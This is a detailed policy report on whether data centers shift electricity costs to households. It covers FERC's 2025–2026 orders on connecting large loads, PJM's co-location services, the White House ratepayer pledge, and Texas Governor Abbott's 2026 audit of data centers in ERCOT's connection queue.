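Researchers disagree about whether data centers have raised other customers' electricity costs. An MIT working paper estimates that they raised US residential rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At July's average of 18.31 cents per kWh, that would be nearly $4 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. Georgia Tech researchers found a small average increase in a subset of counties after their first data center arrived, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by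 the consulting firm E3. E3 found no evidence of systematic cost shifting so far, but acknowledged an exception in PJM. The Data Center Coalition paid for E3's study, so the exception probably deserves more weight than the general conclusion.

E3 compared PJM's capacity auctions for 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 and linked part of the price increase to growing demand, mainly from data centers. Customers did not start paying the higher price until June 2025, after the EPRI data end. The national data also come mostly from a period of slow growth, with total US demand rising only 6% from 2019 to 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Watten and colleagues warn that future supply constraints could reverse their result. Their estimate is reasonable evidence that data centers did not raise average bills much before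 2025, but it is a poor guide to a region short of power plants in 2026.

### Where higher wholesale prices come in

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect in Texas of building 371 announced projects with 38,900 MW of demand by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for 1,000 kWh. About $11 of that came from higher wholesale prices and $5 from transmission charges.

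That total is probably too high as a forecast, since developers may never build many of the projects, but its breakdown is still useful. When Zhou and colleagues assumed that data centers paid no share of transmission costs, the increase for households was 1.87 cents per kWh instead of 1.64, so the data centers' transmission payments saved households 0.23 cents. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers saved households 0.72 cents, about three times as much.

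The economist Severin Borenstein explains why tariffs miss most of this in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026). Even if data centers must pay for their own electricity, their demand can still raise the price everyone else pays. He also questions whether tariffs should address that effect. People don't normally expect gas exporters to compensate other buyers for pushing up domestic gas prices, and electric cars could raise electricity prices too. This is a fair challenge to the idea that every increase is a subsidy. But households with higher bills may not care about the distinction, and legislators have promised to protect them.

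### What a minimum bill covers

In this example, the utility spends $12 million a year on equipment for the same 100 MW project and charges $10 per kW each month, with an 80% minimum. Other customers in the region buy 10 million megawatt-hours a year. If the data center runs at full capacity, it raises the wholesale price by $1 per megawatt-hour.

| Annual amounts | Data center runs at 100 MW | Building stays empty |
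|---|---|---|
| Equipment cost | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Data center's demand charge | $12.0 million | $9.6 million |
| Equipment cost left to others | $0 | $2.4 million |
| Higher wholesale cost for others | $10.0 million | $0 |
| **Total left to others** | **$10.0 million** | **$2.4 million** |

Without the minimum, other customers would have borne the full $12 million loss from the empty building. The minimum removes 80% of that loss. It does not lower their costs in the first column, where the data center meets all its commitments and other customers still pay more than if it had never opened. A developer that brought enough new generation could reduce the $10 million, but Borenstein cautions that this is also complicated to design.

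The result depends on starting conditions. If the grid had spare capacity and the equipment cost only $4 million a year, the operating data center would contribute $8 million toward existing costs, and other customers would be $2 million worse off. If it also had a smaller effect on wholesale prices, they would be better off. Brattle and ESIG's results also varied when they modeled one very large new customer under dozens of scenarios in four US power markets. Roberts (2026) reports in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* that the new customer cut other customers' rates by as much as 6% or raised them by as much as 9%. Much of the difference depended on spare capacity, whether the customer arrived as promised, and the terms it paid under. An earlier paper, ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, adds that higher capacity prices mainly hurt customers who lack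 long-term price protection.

A minimum bill also ends when the contract does. Suppose a $120 million line lasts 40 years, the utility recovers its cost evenly, and the customer leaves after 12 years. The remaining customers must pay the other $84 million unless another large customer takes the capacity. RMI notes that even the longest minimum terms, 20 years, are shorter than the lives of most grid assets.

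Shared costs from elsewhere on the grid are even harder to charge to data centers through a tariff. Borenstein points out that a substation built for a data center may later serve a neighborhood, so charging the first customer for all of it could be unfair. Grid operators therefore spread many such costs over all customers. In PJM, those customers include households in states that have no say over Dominion's tariff.

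### Contracts that outsiders cannot check

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative argue in *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) that households are already paying some of the technology companies' power costs. They reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings, focusing on special contracts. Utilities often ask commissions to keep these contracts' prices confidential, so consumer groups and competing companies may be unable to tell whether a data center is covering its costs. Utilities have a reason to offer low prices to attract data centers, and if a price is too low, they can try to recover the difference from customers who have no other supplier.

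Their review shows how a subsidy could occur and why a commission might miss it, but the same secrecy keeps them from measuring its size. Watten and colleagues found no widespread cost shifting in state data from 2014 to 2024. Within a state, a 1% increase in electricity sales to businesses was associated with a fall of about 0.1% in households' total electricity payments, holding household use constant. This is evidence against a large national transfer from households to businesses, but it does not rule out a bad contract at a particular utility, because one contract would barely change a state average.

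A published tariff lets anyone calculate the bill, which reduces the problem, but only to the extent that the customer agreement follows the tariff. In Florida, commission staff recommended changing how Duke's proposal distinguishes material from non-material terms that the company can negotiate with individual customers.

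## Federal rules for connecting large loads, 2025 and 2026

A state tariff has little effect on costs passed on to a utility from the rest of its regional grid, or on how long the grid operator takes to study a new customer. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to take charge of connecting large loads to the transmission grid. FERC has since ordered changes to regional grid operators' rules, but it has not claimed general authority over these connections.

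### The Energy Department's request

Wright used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the department propose rules to FERC, an independent agency. The proposal covered loads larger than 20 MW and set a deadline of April 30, 2026 for final action, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025). A 22 MW data center would have come under federal connection rules despite being too small for AEP Ohio's tariff.

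*FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*, a blog post from Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site power, describes the proposal's 60-day study for large loads that agreed to curtailment or ran their own generation at or near the connection. By comparison, American Transmission Company estimates that planning and study take 6 to 18 months. The faster study would not have shortened construction, although a customer willing to reduce its demand when the grid is strained might need fewer upgrades.

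Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically exercised jurisdiction over load connections, but argued that it had the power to do so when a large load connects directly to interstate transmission lines (Wright & Talisman, *Secretary of Energy Directs FERC to Initiate Rulemaking*, 2025). FERC's existing standard procedures for connecting power plants gave the department a model.

The legal dispute is whether a connection is part of transmission or part of the retail sale that follows it. If it is part of transmission, FERC can set the study deadlines and deposits. If it is part of the retail sale, the state sets those terms and can also require a developer to accept other conditions before connecting.

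State regulators took the second view. Their national association, NARUC, told FERC that sales to end users "fall squarely within the exclusive jurisdiction" of the states. It also asked FERC not to undercut state decisions about how utilities charge retail customers for generation and whether those customers may buy from another supplier. FERC Commissioner David Rosner supported the department's request but emphasized collaboration with the states, according to RTO Insider's *Rosner Voices Support for Large Load ANOPR*.

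### Three new services for co-located data centers

FERC was already dealing with a narrower problem in PJM. Developers wanted to put data centers beside power plants, but PJM's tariff did not specify how much transmission service such a data center had to take. Different transmission owners therefore treated similar projects differently. FERC had opened a case in February 2025, and on December 18 it ordered PJM to offer four options, three of them new. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* sets out most of the terms in this table:

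| Service | What the customer gets | Main limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network service (existing) | Grid power for its whole demand | PJM bills its whole demand, even if a plant next door supplies part of it |
| Interim network service | Grid power while the transmission owner finishes upgrades | PJM can interrupt it until the upgrades are complete |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of grid power | The customer must stay within its reservation |
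| Non-firm contract demand | Grid power when the lines have room and there is no emergency | PJM does not plan generating capacity for it |

Suppose a 200 MW data center sits beside a plant that supplies 150 MW. With network service, the data center pays for 200 MW of transmission and can draw all of that from the grid if the plant fails. With firm contract demand, it can choose to reserve only 50 MW, but must cut its use by 150 MW when the plant fails. With non-firm service, it avoids the charge for generating capacity but may get nothing from the grid during a shortage.

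Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains that the two contract demand services require a meter separate from the power plant's and equipment that automatically limits how much power the data center draws. Without that equipment, a customer could pay for 50 MW and still draw 200 MW from the grid. FERC also included an "anti-toggling" rule, which keeps customers from switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit conditions in the capacity market, according to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026).

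FERC also told PJM to rewrite its rules on netting, which subtract a site's own generation from its demand before PJM calculates charges. PJM had adopted them for small customers, such as homes with rooftop solar panels. Under these rules, a data center with 200 MW of demand and a 200 MW plant could have a net demand of zero and pay almost nothing toward the grid, although it would need the grid as soon as the plant stopped. FERC found that this shifted costs to others and raised reliability concerns.

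Several parties argued that co-location was a state matter, at least where a retail customer was behind a plant's meter. FERC rejected this, partly because it has exclusive jurisdiction over connecting power plants to interstate transmission lines, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. That reasoning is stronger for co-location than for an ordinary data center, which has no power plant for FERC to regulate.

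FERC took another six months to work out the details. It accepted part of PJM's first attempt in April 2026, then set rates and terms for the new services in June. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) notes that FERC also wanted the netting threshold to depend on the size of the load rather than the generator.

### The six orders of June 2026

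FERC did not adopt a national rule by the Secretary's deadline. In April it said it intended to act, and on June 18 it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction. Its finding that PJM's tariff lacked clear provisions for large loads also applied to the other five operators' tariffs.

The orders rest on section 206 of the Federal Power Act. This lets FERC investigate an existing rate or term on its own initiative and make the utility justify or replace it, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains. The orders changed no tariff by themselves. According to FERC's fact sheet, each operator had to address five matters:

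- faster procedures for requesting and studying transmission service, including alternatives to conventional lines
- protection against cost shifting, and more openness about transmission costs
- co-location and on-site generation
- new services for loads that can reduce their demand
- joint study of large loads and the power plants that would serve them

The operators had until July 20 to report how they would secure enough generation, and until August 17 to defend their tariffs or propose changes. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that they could ask for up to 90 more days. FERC also told them to give developers a reasonable time to finish nearly complete agreements, so a project close to signing would not have to start again.

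FERC chose this route because it considered a national rulemaking too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026). In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), analysts said the orders also shielded FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. The orders concerned only tariffs that FERC already regulated.

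The drawback was a slower and less uniform result. On the same day, Texas's utility commission approved a single process for studying large loads across ERCOT. The energy consultant Arushi Sharma Frank told Utility Dive that FERC had "punted" the design to others, although she thought this was unavoidable because grids differ. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce their own, as Howland reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026).

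Consumer advocates from five states said the PJM order failed to address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026). The fact sheet does list cost shifting, but it separates costs shifted among transmission customers, which FERC regulates, from costs shifted among retail customers, which it leaves to the states, and either kind of shift can hurt households.

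### What the grid operators proposed

In August, FERC extended the deadline to November 16 for five grid operators and November 20 for SPP. All six chose to propose changes and filed between November 13 and 19. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, describes the proposed terms in an investment newsletter that also promotes a maker of grid equipment. His account draws on the filings and a law firm's analysis of them, so it is more useful for the terms than for his predictions about who will profit.

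| Grid operator | Price at which non-firm loads face automatic curtailment | Other proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | No price in Gayed's comparison | One-year joint study; curtailment within five minutes |
| MISO (central US) | $100 per MWh | $250,000 non-refundable application fee; customer pays for upgrades even if it never builds |
| SPP (central US) | $25 per MWh | Limit on upgrade costs that the whole region pays |
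| New York | $200 per MWh | |
| New England | $250 per MWh | |

California's operator also filed, but Gayed gives no curtailment price for it.

The trigger prices determine how dependable non-firm service would be. At $25 per MWh, customers in SPP might lose power quite often, while those in New England could keep running until the price was ten times as high. A developer comparing two sites would need to know how many hours a year the local price exceeds the trigger, which matters more than the trigger itself.

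SPP would limit regional funding of upgrades to $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less, so the $25 million limit applies to any project above 50 MW. If the 100 MW project from earlier needed $90 million of network upgrades, regional rates would not cover at least $65 million of it, and the developer would presumably pay a large part of that. MISO's fee is easier to afford, though it is more than twice the flat study fee in Texas.

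PJM would open its three new services to any qualifying large load, including those with no power plant beside them. In exchange for faster service, the customer would have to reduce its demand within five minutes of an instruction, compared with 30 minutes for co-located data centers in Texas. One failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. This is a much stronger penalty than a fee, because a data center without its own generation could lose a third of a year's operation for missing one instruction.

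Five weeks earlier, FERC had rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC wrote that the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'", most notably retail sales, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

The November proposal may do better because it ties curtailment to the kind of transmission service a customer orders, and FERC had required those services for co-located loads. The October plan instead tied curtailment to how a retail customer's electricity supply would keep up with its demand. The distinction may be hard to maintain, since PJM would also interrupt non-firm service when a generation shortage causes an emergency.

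### Duke Energy Carolinas

The June orders did not apply to regions without a regional grid operator, including the Carolinas, where Duke Energy runs its own transmission system. FERC left the Energy Department's rulemaking docket open for possible action in those regions, according to White & Case. On October 9, 2026, FERC approved measures that Duke Energy Carolinas had proposed to protect its customers from the cost of connecting large loads.

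An earlier case shows why transmission terms matter even where a state has a retail tariff. It concerned a proposed transmission service agreement between Duke Energy Carolinas and a customer called Lockhart. In a concurrence on FERC's website, a commissioner wrote that customers should "pay their fair share of system costs". If the two companies proposed a different pricing structure, they would have to show how it reflected Lockhart's continued use of the transmission system and protected other customers. A transmission customer that pays too little can shift costs onto Duke's other transmission customers, and a minimum charge in Duke's retail tariff would not prevent that.

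Howland's *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (2026) reports that Rosner said the terms FERC approved in October offered "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections". He also said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" and that FERC might need to take further action. His criticism fits events since June. FERC had ordered regional operators to address cost shifting but had not yet approved their responses, and utilities elsewhere were under no similar order.

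Duke's retail terms went through a separate process. Two days before FERC's decision, *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (Turner, 2026) reported that the company had reached an agreement with data center operators in North Carolina, though environmental groups thought it fell short. North Carolina's commission approved a version in November. The Public Service Commission of South Carolina has opened a separate case on contract length, minimum demand, collateral and exit rules. A data center can therefore face the same federal transmission terms in either state but different retail terms.

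### The White House pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They made five commitments:

1. Build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centers need, and pay its full cost. "Where possible", they will add more than they use.
2. Pay for all new power delivery upgrades their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs".
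3. "Voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether they use it or not.
4. Hire locally and set up training programs.
5. Coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible", make backup generators available when power is scarce.

The second and third commitments resemble terms that state commissions already impose, and the fifth resembles the backup requirement in Texas. The first goes further than most American tariffs. A data center running at full capacity can raise wholesale prices even if it is subject to a minimum bill, but enough new generation could prevent that increase.

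The pledge has no enforcement clause, sets no dates, requires no reports and does not define an "adequate" contribution to network upgrades. POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* calls it non-regulatory. At the signing, one speaker said the companies were "making themselves accountable" to the president and the American people, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). This political accountability could matter to companies that need federal goodwill, but a household with a higher bill could not use it to get a refund.

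The president also described the pledge in stronger terms than its text. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) says the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The pledge's text commits them to protect consumers from price increases, mainly by paying their own costs. A company could pay those costs and its demand could still raise prices for everyone else if its new power plants came online late.

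In July, the administration extended the pledge to more than 200 utilities, developers, governors and state legislators, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* (2026). This made the pledge somewhat more practical, because a technology company cannot create a separate rate. A utility has to propose it, and a state commission usually has to approve it. Once the rate is in place, the company owes the money under the tariff, regardless of the pledge.

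State commissions can also use the pledge in other decisions. In September 2026, North Carolina's regulators refused Duke permission for a gas plant, citing its "staggering" cost and uncertain need. In their order, they mentioned Duke's commitment to the pledge and said the company had not established to what extent the plant was meant to serve data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over 'staggering' cost*). Without that information, the commission could not tell whether data centers would pay for the plant. The pledge did not oblige the commission to refuse, but it gave regulators a public promise to test Duke's request against.

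### What a state can still require alone

Outside Texas, the division now looks roughly like this:

| Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Minimum bill, contract length, collateral and exit fee in a retail tariff | State commission |
| Division of a utility's costs among its retail customers | State commission |
| Who may sell electricity to a data center | State |
| Where companies may build data centers and power plants | State and local authorities |
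| A regional grid operator's procedure for studying transmission requests | Grid operator, with FERC approval |
| Interruptible transmission service and the penalties for ignoring an instruction | Grid operator, with FERC approval |
| How on-site generation reduces transmission charges | Grid operator or transmission owner, with FERC approval |
| Division of regional transmission costs among utilities | Transmission owners or grid operator, with FERC approval |

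A state could probably also require large data centers to bring new generation, since FERC's October decision treated retail customers' electricity supply as a state matter. To impose the same rule, a regional operator would need a different legal basis from the one FERC rejected.

Texas law makes backup generators available in emergencies, and the federal government can do something similar for a few days at a time. In January 2026, an emergency order let Duke direct data centers and other large customers to run their backup generation as a last resort. The order lasted from January 26 to 30, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). A state that wants a permanent duty to run backup generation in emergencies still has to write it into law or retail service terms.

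The largest open question, which Wright raised in 2025, is whether FERC can regulate the connection of a data center that has no power plant beside it. FERC has avoided answering it. For now, states and utilities can keep their own entry fees, land requirements and disclosure rules for such customers, but a later federal rule could replace some of these terms.

States also have indirect influence over the new federal services. PJM offers them to transmission customers, often utilities or other power suppliers, that serve data centers. Where only the local utility may sell electricity at retail, a data center would probably need that utility's cooperation to use these services. The state commission could then set its own minimum bill or collateral requirement for the retail service, even though FERC had approved the transmission service.

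## The Texas audit of data centers, June to December 2026

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott told state regulators to stop advancing data centers through the grid connection process until they had audited every project in it. Developers had to answer questions about subsidies, water, neighbors and ownership as well as electricity. Texas already had a law on large loads, SB 6, but most of these questions went beyond it.

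### Batch Zero

The audit interrupted a new process for studying requests to connect to the grid. By August, ERCOT had requests for about 474,000 MW, more than five times the record demand on its grid, and about 90% came from data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The queue had grown by about 36,000 MW since June.

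Studying so many projects one at a time is slow because each project's result depends on the projects ahead of it in the queue. Suppose three developers each want 100 MW from a line with 250 MW to spare. The first two fit, and the third needs an upgrade. If the first developer then withdraws, the third no longer needs the upgrade, and engineers have to redo its study. If they study all three together, they can plan for the shared 50 MW shortfall from the start.

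On June 18, the PUCT approved a framework for doing this with loads of 75 MW and above. ERCOT calls the first group Batch Zero. As the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), ERCOT must put each project into one of three classes:

- **Base Load:** earlier studies of the project are sufficient.
- **Studied Load:** the project needs more study in Batch Zero.
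- **Later study:** the project has to wait for a future round.

The framework also has a path for loads that accept curtailment when the local grid reaches its limits. In the example above, the third data center could connect before the upgrade if it agreed to drop to 50 MW whenever the other two were using their full 100 MW. SB 6's emergency cuts, by contrast, deal with a shortage of power across the whole grid.

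The August directive changed much of the schedule:

| Original date | Step | Position after the directive |
|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2026 | Applications due | Deadline had passed |
| August 7 | ERCOT tells each project its class | ERCOT asked the PUCT to waive the deadline |
| Mid-August | ERCOT finishes its long-term demand forecast | Delayed |
| August 31 | Developers correct faults in their technical models | ERCOT proposed 24 days from a late notice |
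| April 9, 2027 | ERCOT issues study results | No extension requested in August |

The change to the August 31 deadline had a different cause. ERCOT had received more technical data than it could review in time.

The delay to the forecast could affect projects long after the pause, because planners use the forecast to decide which lines to build. ERCOT wanted to add Base Load projects to the forecast only after checking them. That should make the forecast more realistic, but a real project might wait longer for a line if planners had not yet counted it.

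### From costs to a pause

In his first directive, on June 10, Abbott told the PUCT to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need and to ensure that connecting them lowered household bills. The second demand is harder to meet because data centers would have to pay more than it costs to serve them.

According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, the PUCT and ERCOT had until July 17 to report what they had done, what limits they faced and which new laws they wanted. Abbott published their reply a week later in *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The reply listed measures that regulators had finished or begun, including a new screening process, changes to how data centers pay for infrastructure, and a requirement that new data centers quickly reduce their demand when ERCOT tells them to.

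According to the reply, regulators were also requiring data centers to contribute "toward meaningfully reducing residential electric bills". In September, the PUCT dropped the non-refundable connection fee, a possible source of that money, but its review of transmission charges might still provide some.

The regulators asked the legislature to make three changes in 2027. The first would extend the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act, a state law on foreign access to critical infrastructure, to large data centers. The second would have data centers register with the regulators, so that the state would have accurate information about water and electricity. The third would clarify the regulators' authority to set further reliability requirements.

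Ten days after releasing this reply, Abbott ordered the audit without waiting for the legislature. In his letter, he complained that some data centers had not complied with the PUCT's recent survey of their water and power use. Under the new directive, a developer that failed to comply could lose its connection to the grid.

### Five disclosures and few standards

Abbott asked for information in five areas. The table compares them with the duties in SB 6 and with changes that officials or candidates wanted from the 2027 legislature. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, was running against Abbott for governor.

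| Disclosure | What the developer reports | Related duty in SB 6 | Proposals for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public subsidies | Tax breaks, grants and other aid, received or expected | None | Repeal certain tax exemptions (Abbott); end all subsidies (Hinojosa) |
| Power | Annual and peak use, on-site generation, other ways to rely less on the grid | Report backup generators; accept emergency cuts | Clarify power to add reliability requirements (regulators) |
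| Water and cooling | Annual and peak use, water sources, cooling technology | None | Require water-efficient cooling (Abbott); void water contracts that threaten a community's supply (Hinojosa) |
| Community impact | Noise, light, distance from neighbors, traffic, emergency plans | None | Require community protections (Abbott); give residents a say over projects (Hinojosa) |
| Ownership | Owners and controlling interests | Prove control of the site | Extend the law on foreign access (regulators) |

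DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026) describes Abbott's proposals, and Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026) describes Hinojosa's.

The directive required developers to disclose facts about their projects but set no new limits on the projects themselves. Suppose one developer plans a 100 MW data center that recycles its cooling water, and another plans one of the same size that uses a small town's wells. Both meet the water requirement if they answer truthfully. A developer can also report a large tax break without losing its place, because Abbott set no maximum.

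Abbott told regulators to refuse any project that violated state law or their own requirements, which already included SB 6's rules on site control, study fees and financial security. ERCOT could therefore use the audit to reject a developer that had falsely claimed to control its land, but the audit gave it no stated basis for rejecting one that accurately reported its noise.

Disclosure can still lead to standards later. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from some sales taxes, and DLA Piper reports that these exemptions cost an estimated $14.6 million in the 2014–2015 budget period and are projected to cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029. A project-by-project list of subsidies would help lawmakers judge what the state gets for that money.

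The ownership question is the least clear. Gibson Dunn notes that Abbott did not specify how much of a company's structure developers had to reveal. For a site like Crusoe Load Two, the data center planned beside the Goodnight wind farm, the project company's name would be little help in identifying who ultimately controlled it. AEP Ohio's sworn statement on foreign adversaries is narrower but more precise.

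None of the five areas covered what a data center's computers were used for. A developer had to describe its cooling system but did not have to say whether it would train AI models there or how anyone would test those models.

### How ERCOT ran the audit

Developers had submitted signed statements about their Batch Zero projects earlier in the year. ERCOT had already planned to check these statements after telling developers their projects' classes and before issuing the study results in 2027. Abbott's directive moved the checks ahead of classification and added the new disclosures.

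On August 14, ERCOT officials told the PUCT that the audit would cover about 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers, with 200,000 MW of future demand, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The projects average roughly 670 to 800 MW each, far more than the 100 MW example in earlier sections. Together, they account for only about 42% of the demand in ERCOT's queue.

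ERCOT planned to send similar questions to projects between 25 and 75 MW, which are too small for Batch Zero and SB 6's entry terms. It estimated their combined demand at 8,766 MW. Since each project is smaller than 75 MW, there must be at least 117. This is consistent with the total of more than 400 recipients that Weber (2026) reported in *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*.

The audit had two parts. In the first, ERCOT asked Batch Zero developers for evidence to support their earlier statements. In the second, it asked about the governor's community topics. ERCOT released the second set of questions on September 18, more than six weeks after the directive, as Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway*. The PUCT adopted the softer connection rule the same day, which gave developers easier financial terms. ERCOT was also checking whether large projects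 were ready to build.

Answers to both parts were mandatory, but the penalties varied. ERCOT said a large load would become ineligible for Batch Zero if it did not respond to the verification questions or had submitted materially false information. Gibson Dunn describes no separate penalty for ignoring the community questions. Losing eligibility also would not affect a 40 MW project that was never in Batch Zero. In both cases, the main threat was Abbott's broader instruction to deny a connection.

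Even exclusion from Batch Zero is milder than a permanent refusal, because a developer could presumably apply for a later study. But the developer would not receive study results in April 2027 and could lose its place to a competitor, which might be enough to make it answer.

Some projects were close to operating when the pause began. ERCOT expected to include six large loads in its August assessment of grid stability and said 17 might qualify for the November one. It asked to keep assessing these loads during the audit but said this did not authorize them to take power. The projects could therefore finish some of the technical work while they waited.

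The directive did not affect data centers already operating, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. Many planned projects were also outside its scope, KUT reported in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The directive had the most leverage over developers that needed a large new connection from ERCOT, and much less over those that already had power or could do without the grid.

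ERCOT first told the PUCT that the audit would take several months but fewer than nine. A week later, it was aiming to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). It planned to send the PUCT updates and file a final report. In early December, it was unconfirmed whether ERCOT had filed that report or refused any project because of the audit.

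### The companies' commitments

Developers had good reason to cooperate. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49,800 MW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Completing a questionnaire would cost far less, even if it took lawyers and engineers several weeks.

Within a week, a growing group of operators had publicly committed to the governor's standards. Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that the group included Dallas-based Skybox Datacenters and Mara, an Austin bitcoin miner that also develops large data centers. Power companies endorsed ERCOT's batch framework at about the same time.

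Calling these commitments "standards" makes them sound firmer than the directive behind them. A company that promised only to complete the audit offered nothing beyond what ERCOT was already demanding. A promise to use less water or refuse tax breaks would go beyond SB 6, but no company is confirmed to have promised a specific limit. A regulator would struggle to enforce a general promise to protect communities unless the company also put measurable terms into a permit or contract.

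In *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott's Data Center Plan* (2026), Hinojosa's campaign argued that a governor's guidelines are not laws and asked what would happen if companies did not comply. The audit included a consequence for developers that refused to provide information while they waited for a connection, but none for a company that answered honestly, connected, and then used more water than it had projected.

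The White House's pledge on electricity costs has a similar weakness. Abbott had more immediate leverage than the White House because his regulators could delay a data center's connection to the grid, but that leverage shrinks once the data center is connected.

### Whether a governor could order the audit

The directive was a letter to the chairman of the PUCT and the chief executive of ERCOT. The governor appoints the PUCT's commissioners, with the consent of the state Senate, and the PUCT oversees ERCOT, so the governor has considerable influence over both. However, a letter does not change a statute or a utility rule.

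On August 10, ERCOT asked the PUCT for good-cause exceptions rather than treating the letter as enough to cancel its deadlines. The formal authority to change the schedule thus came from the PUCT. The existing requirement to verify Batch Zero projects gave regulators a separate reason to act.

The legal basis for the first part of the audit is fairly strong. SB 6 already requires disclosures about site control, competing requests and backup generators, so verifying them is a natural next step. It also supports questions about peak demand and on-site generation, since both affect how ERCOT plans the grid and handles emergencies.

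The basis for the other questions is weaker. SB 6 does not require developers to disclose subsidies, water use or plans for noise and traffic. Corporate ownership matters mainly for one of the law's co-location exemptions, and there is no general duty to disclose everyone with a controlling interest.

Abbott justified the whole audit as a way "[t]o keep the grid stable and reliable". That could justify questions about ownership, if a hostile owner might switch off a large load to disrupt the grid. It is harder to justify questions about the height of a sound barrier or the design of an access road this way. Regulators might have other powers to collect such information, but collecting it is different from refusing electric service to a developer that withholds it.

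The regulators' July reply partly supports this doubt. They had asked lawmakers to clarify their power to impose further reliability requirements and to create a registration duty covering water. Agencies sometimes ask for clearer authority just to avoid a lawsuit, so the request was not an admission that they had none, but it suggests that they did not consider existing law fully sufficient.

Some critics said Abbott needed to call the legislature into session to pass binding laws, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). Hinojosa agreed that Texas needed new laws but thought a governor could act alone in the meantime. In July she said Abbott had the "sole unique authority" to issue an emergency executive order, Courier Texas reported in *Texas Democrats call for more data center accountability*. She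 was describing a broader power than Abbott used in his August letter, which Gibson Dunn said was not a moratorium on data center development.

A developer that lost its connection only because it ignored the community questions would probably have the clearest legal case against the directive. It could argue that it had met every term in SB 6 and ERCOT's rules, and that no statute made its traffic plan a condition of electric service. A developer that had lied about its land would have a much weaker case. Most companies had little incentive to sue, since a lawsuit could take longer than answering the questions.

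### Criticism during the campaign

Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers questioned early on how much the audit would do to curb data center growth with key details missing. Industry leaders had already praised the audit, perhaps because they considered its questions reasonable or because they expected it to change very little.

ERCOT later provided some of the missing details, including the questions and a target date, but not limits on water use or subsidies. The criticism therefore still applied to the part of the audit that mattered most to people living near a proposed site.

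Hinojosa's campaign went further in *Hinojosa on Abbott's Data Center Political Theater* (2026), saying that the pause could last a single day and that Abbott had taken millions of dollars from data center executives. The pause lasted longer than a day. The day after the November election, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) still described the pause as one that the next governor might continue.

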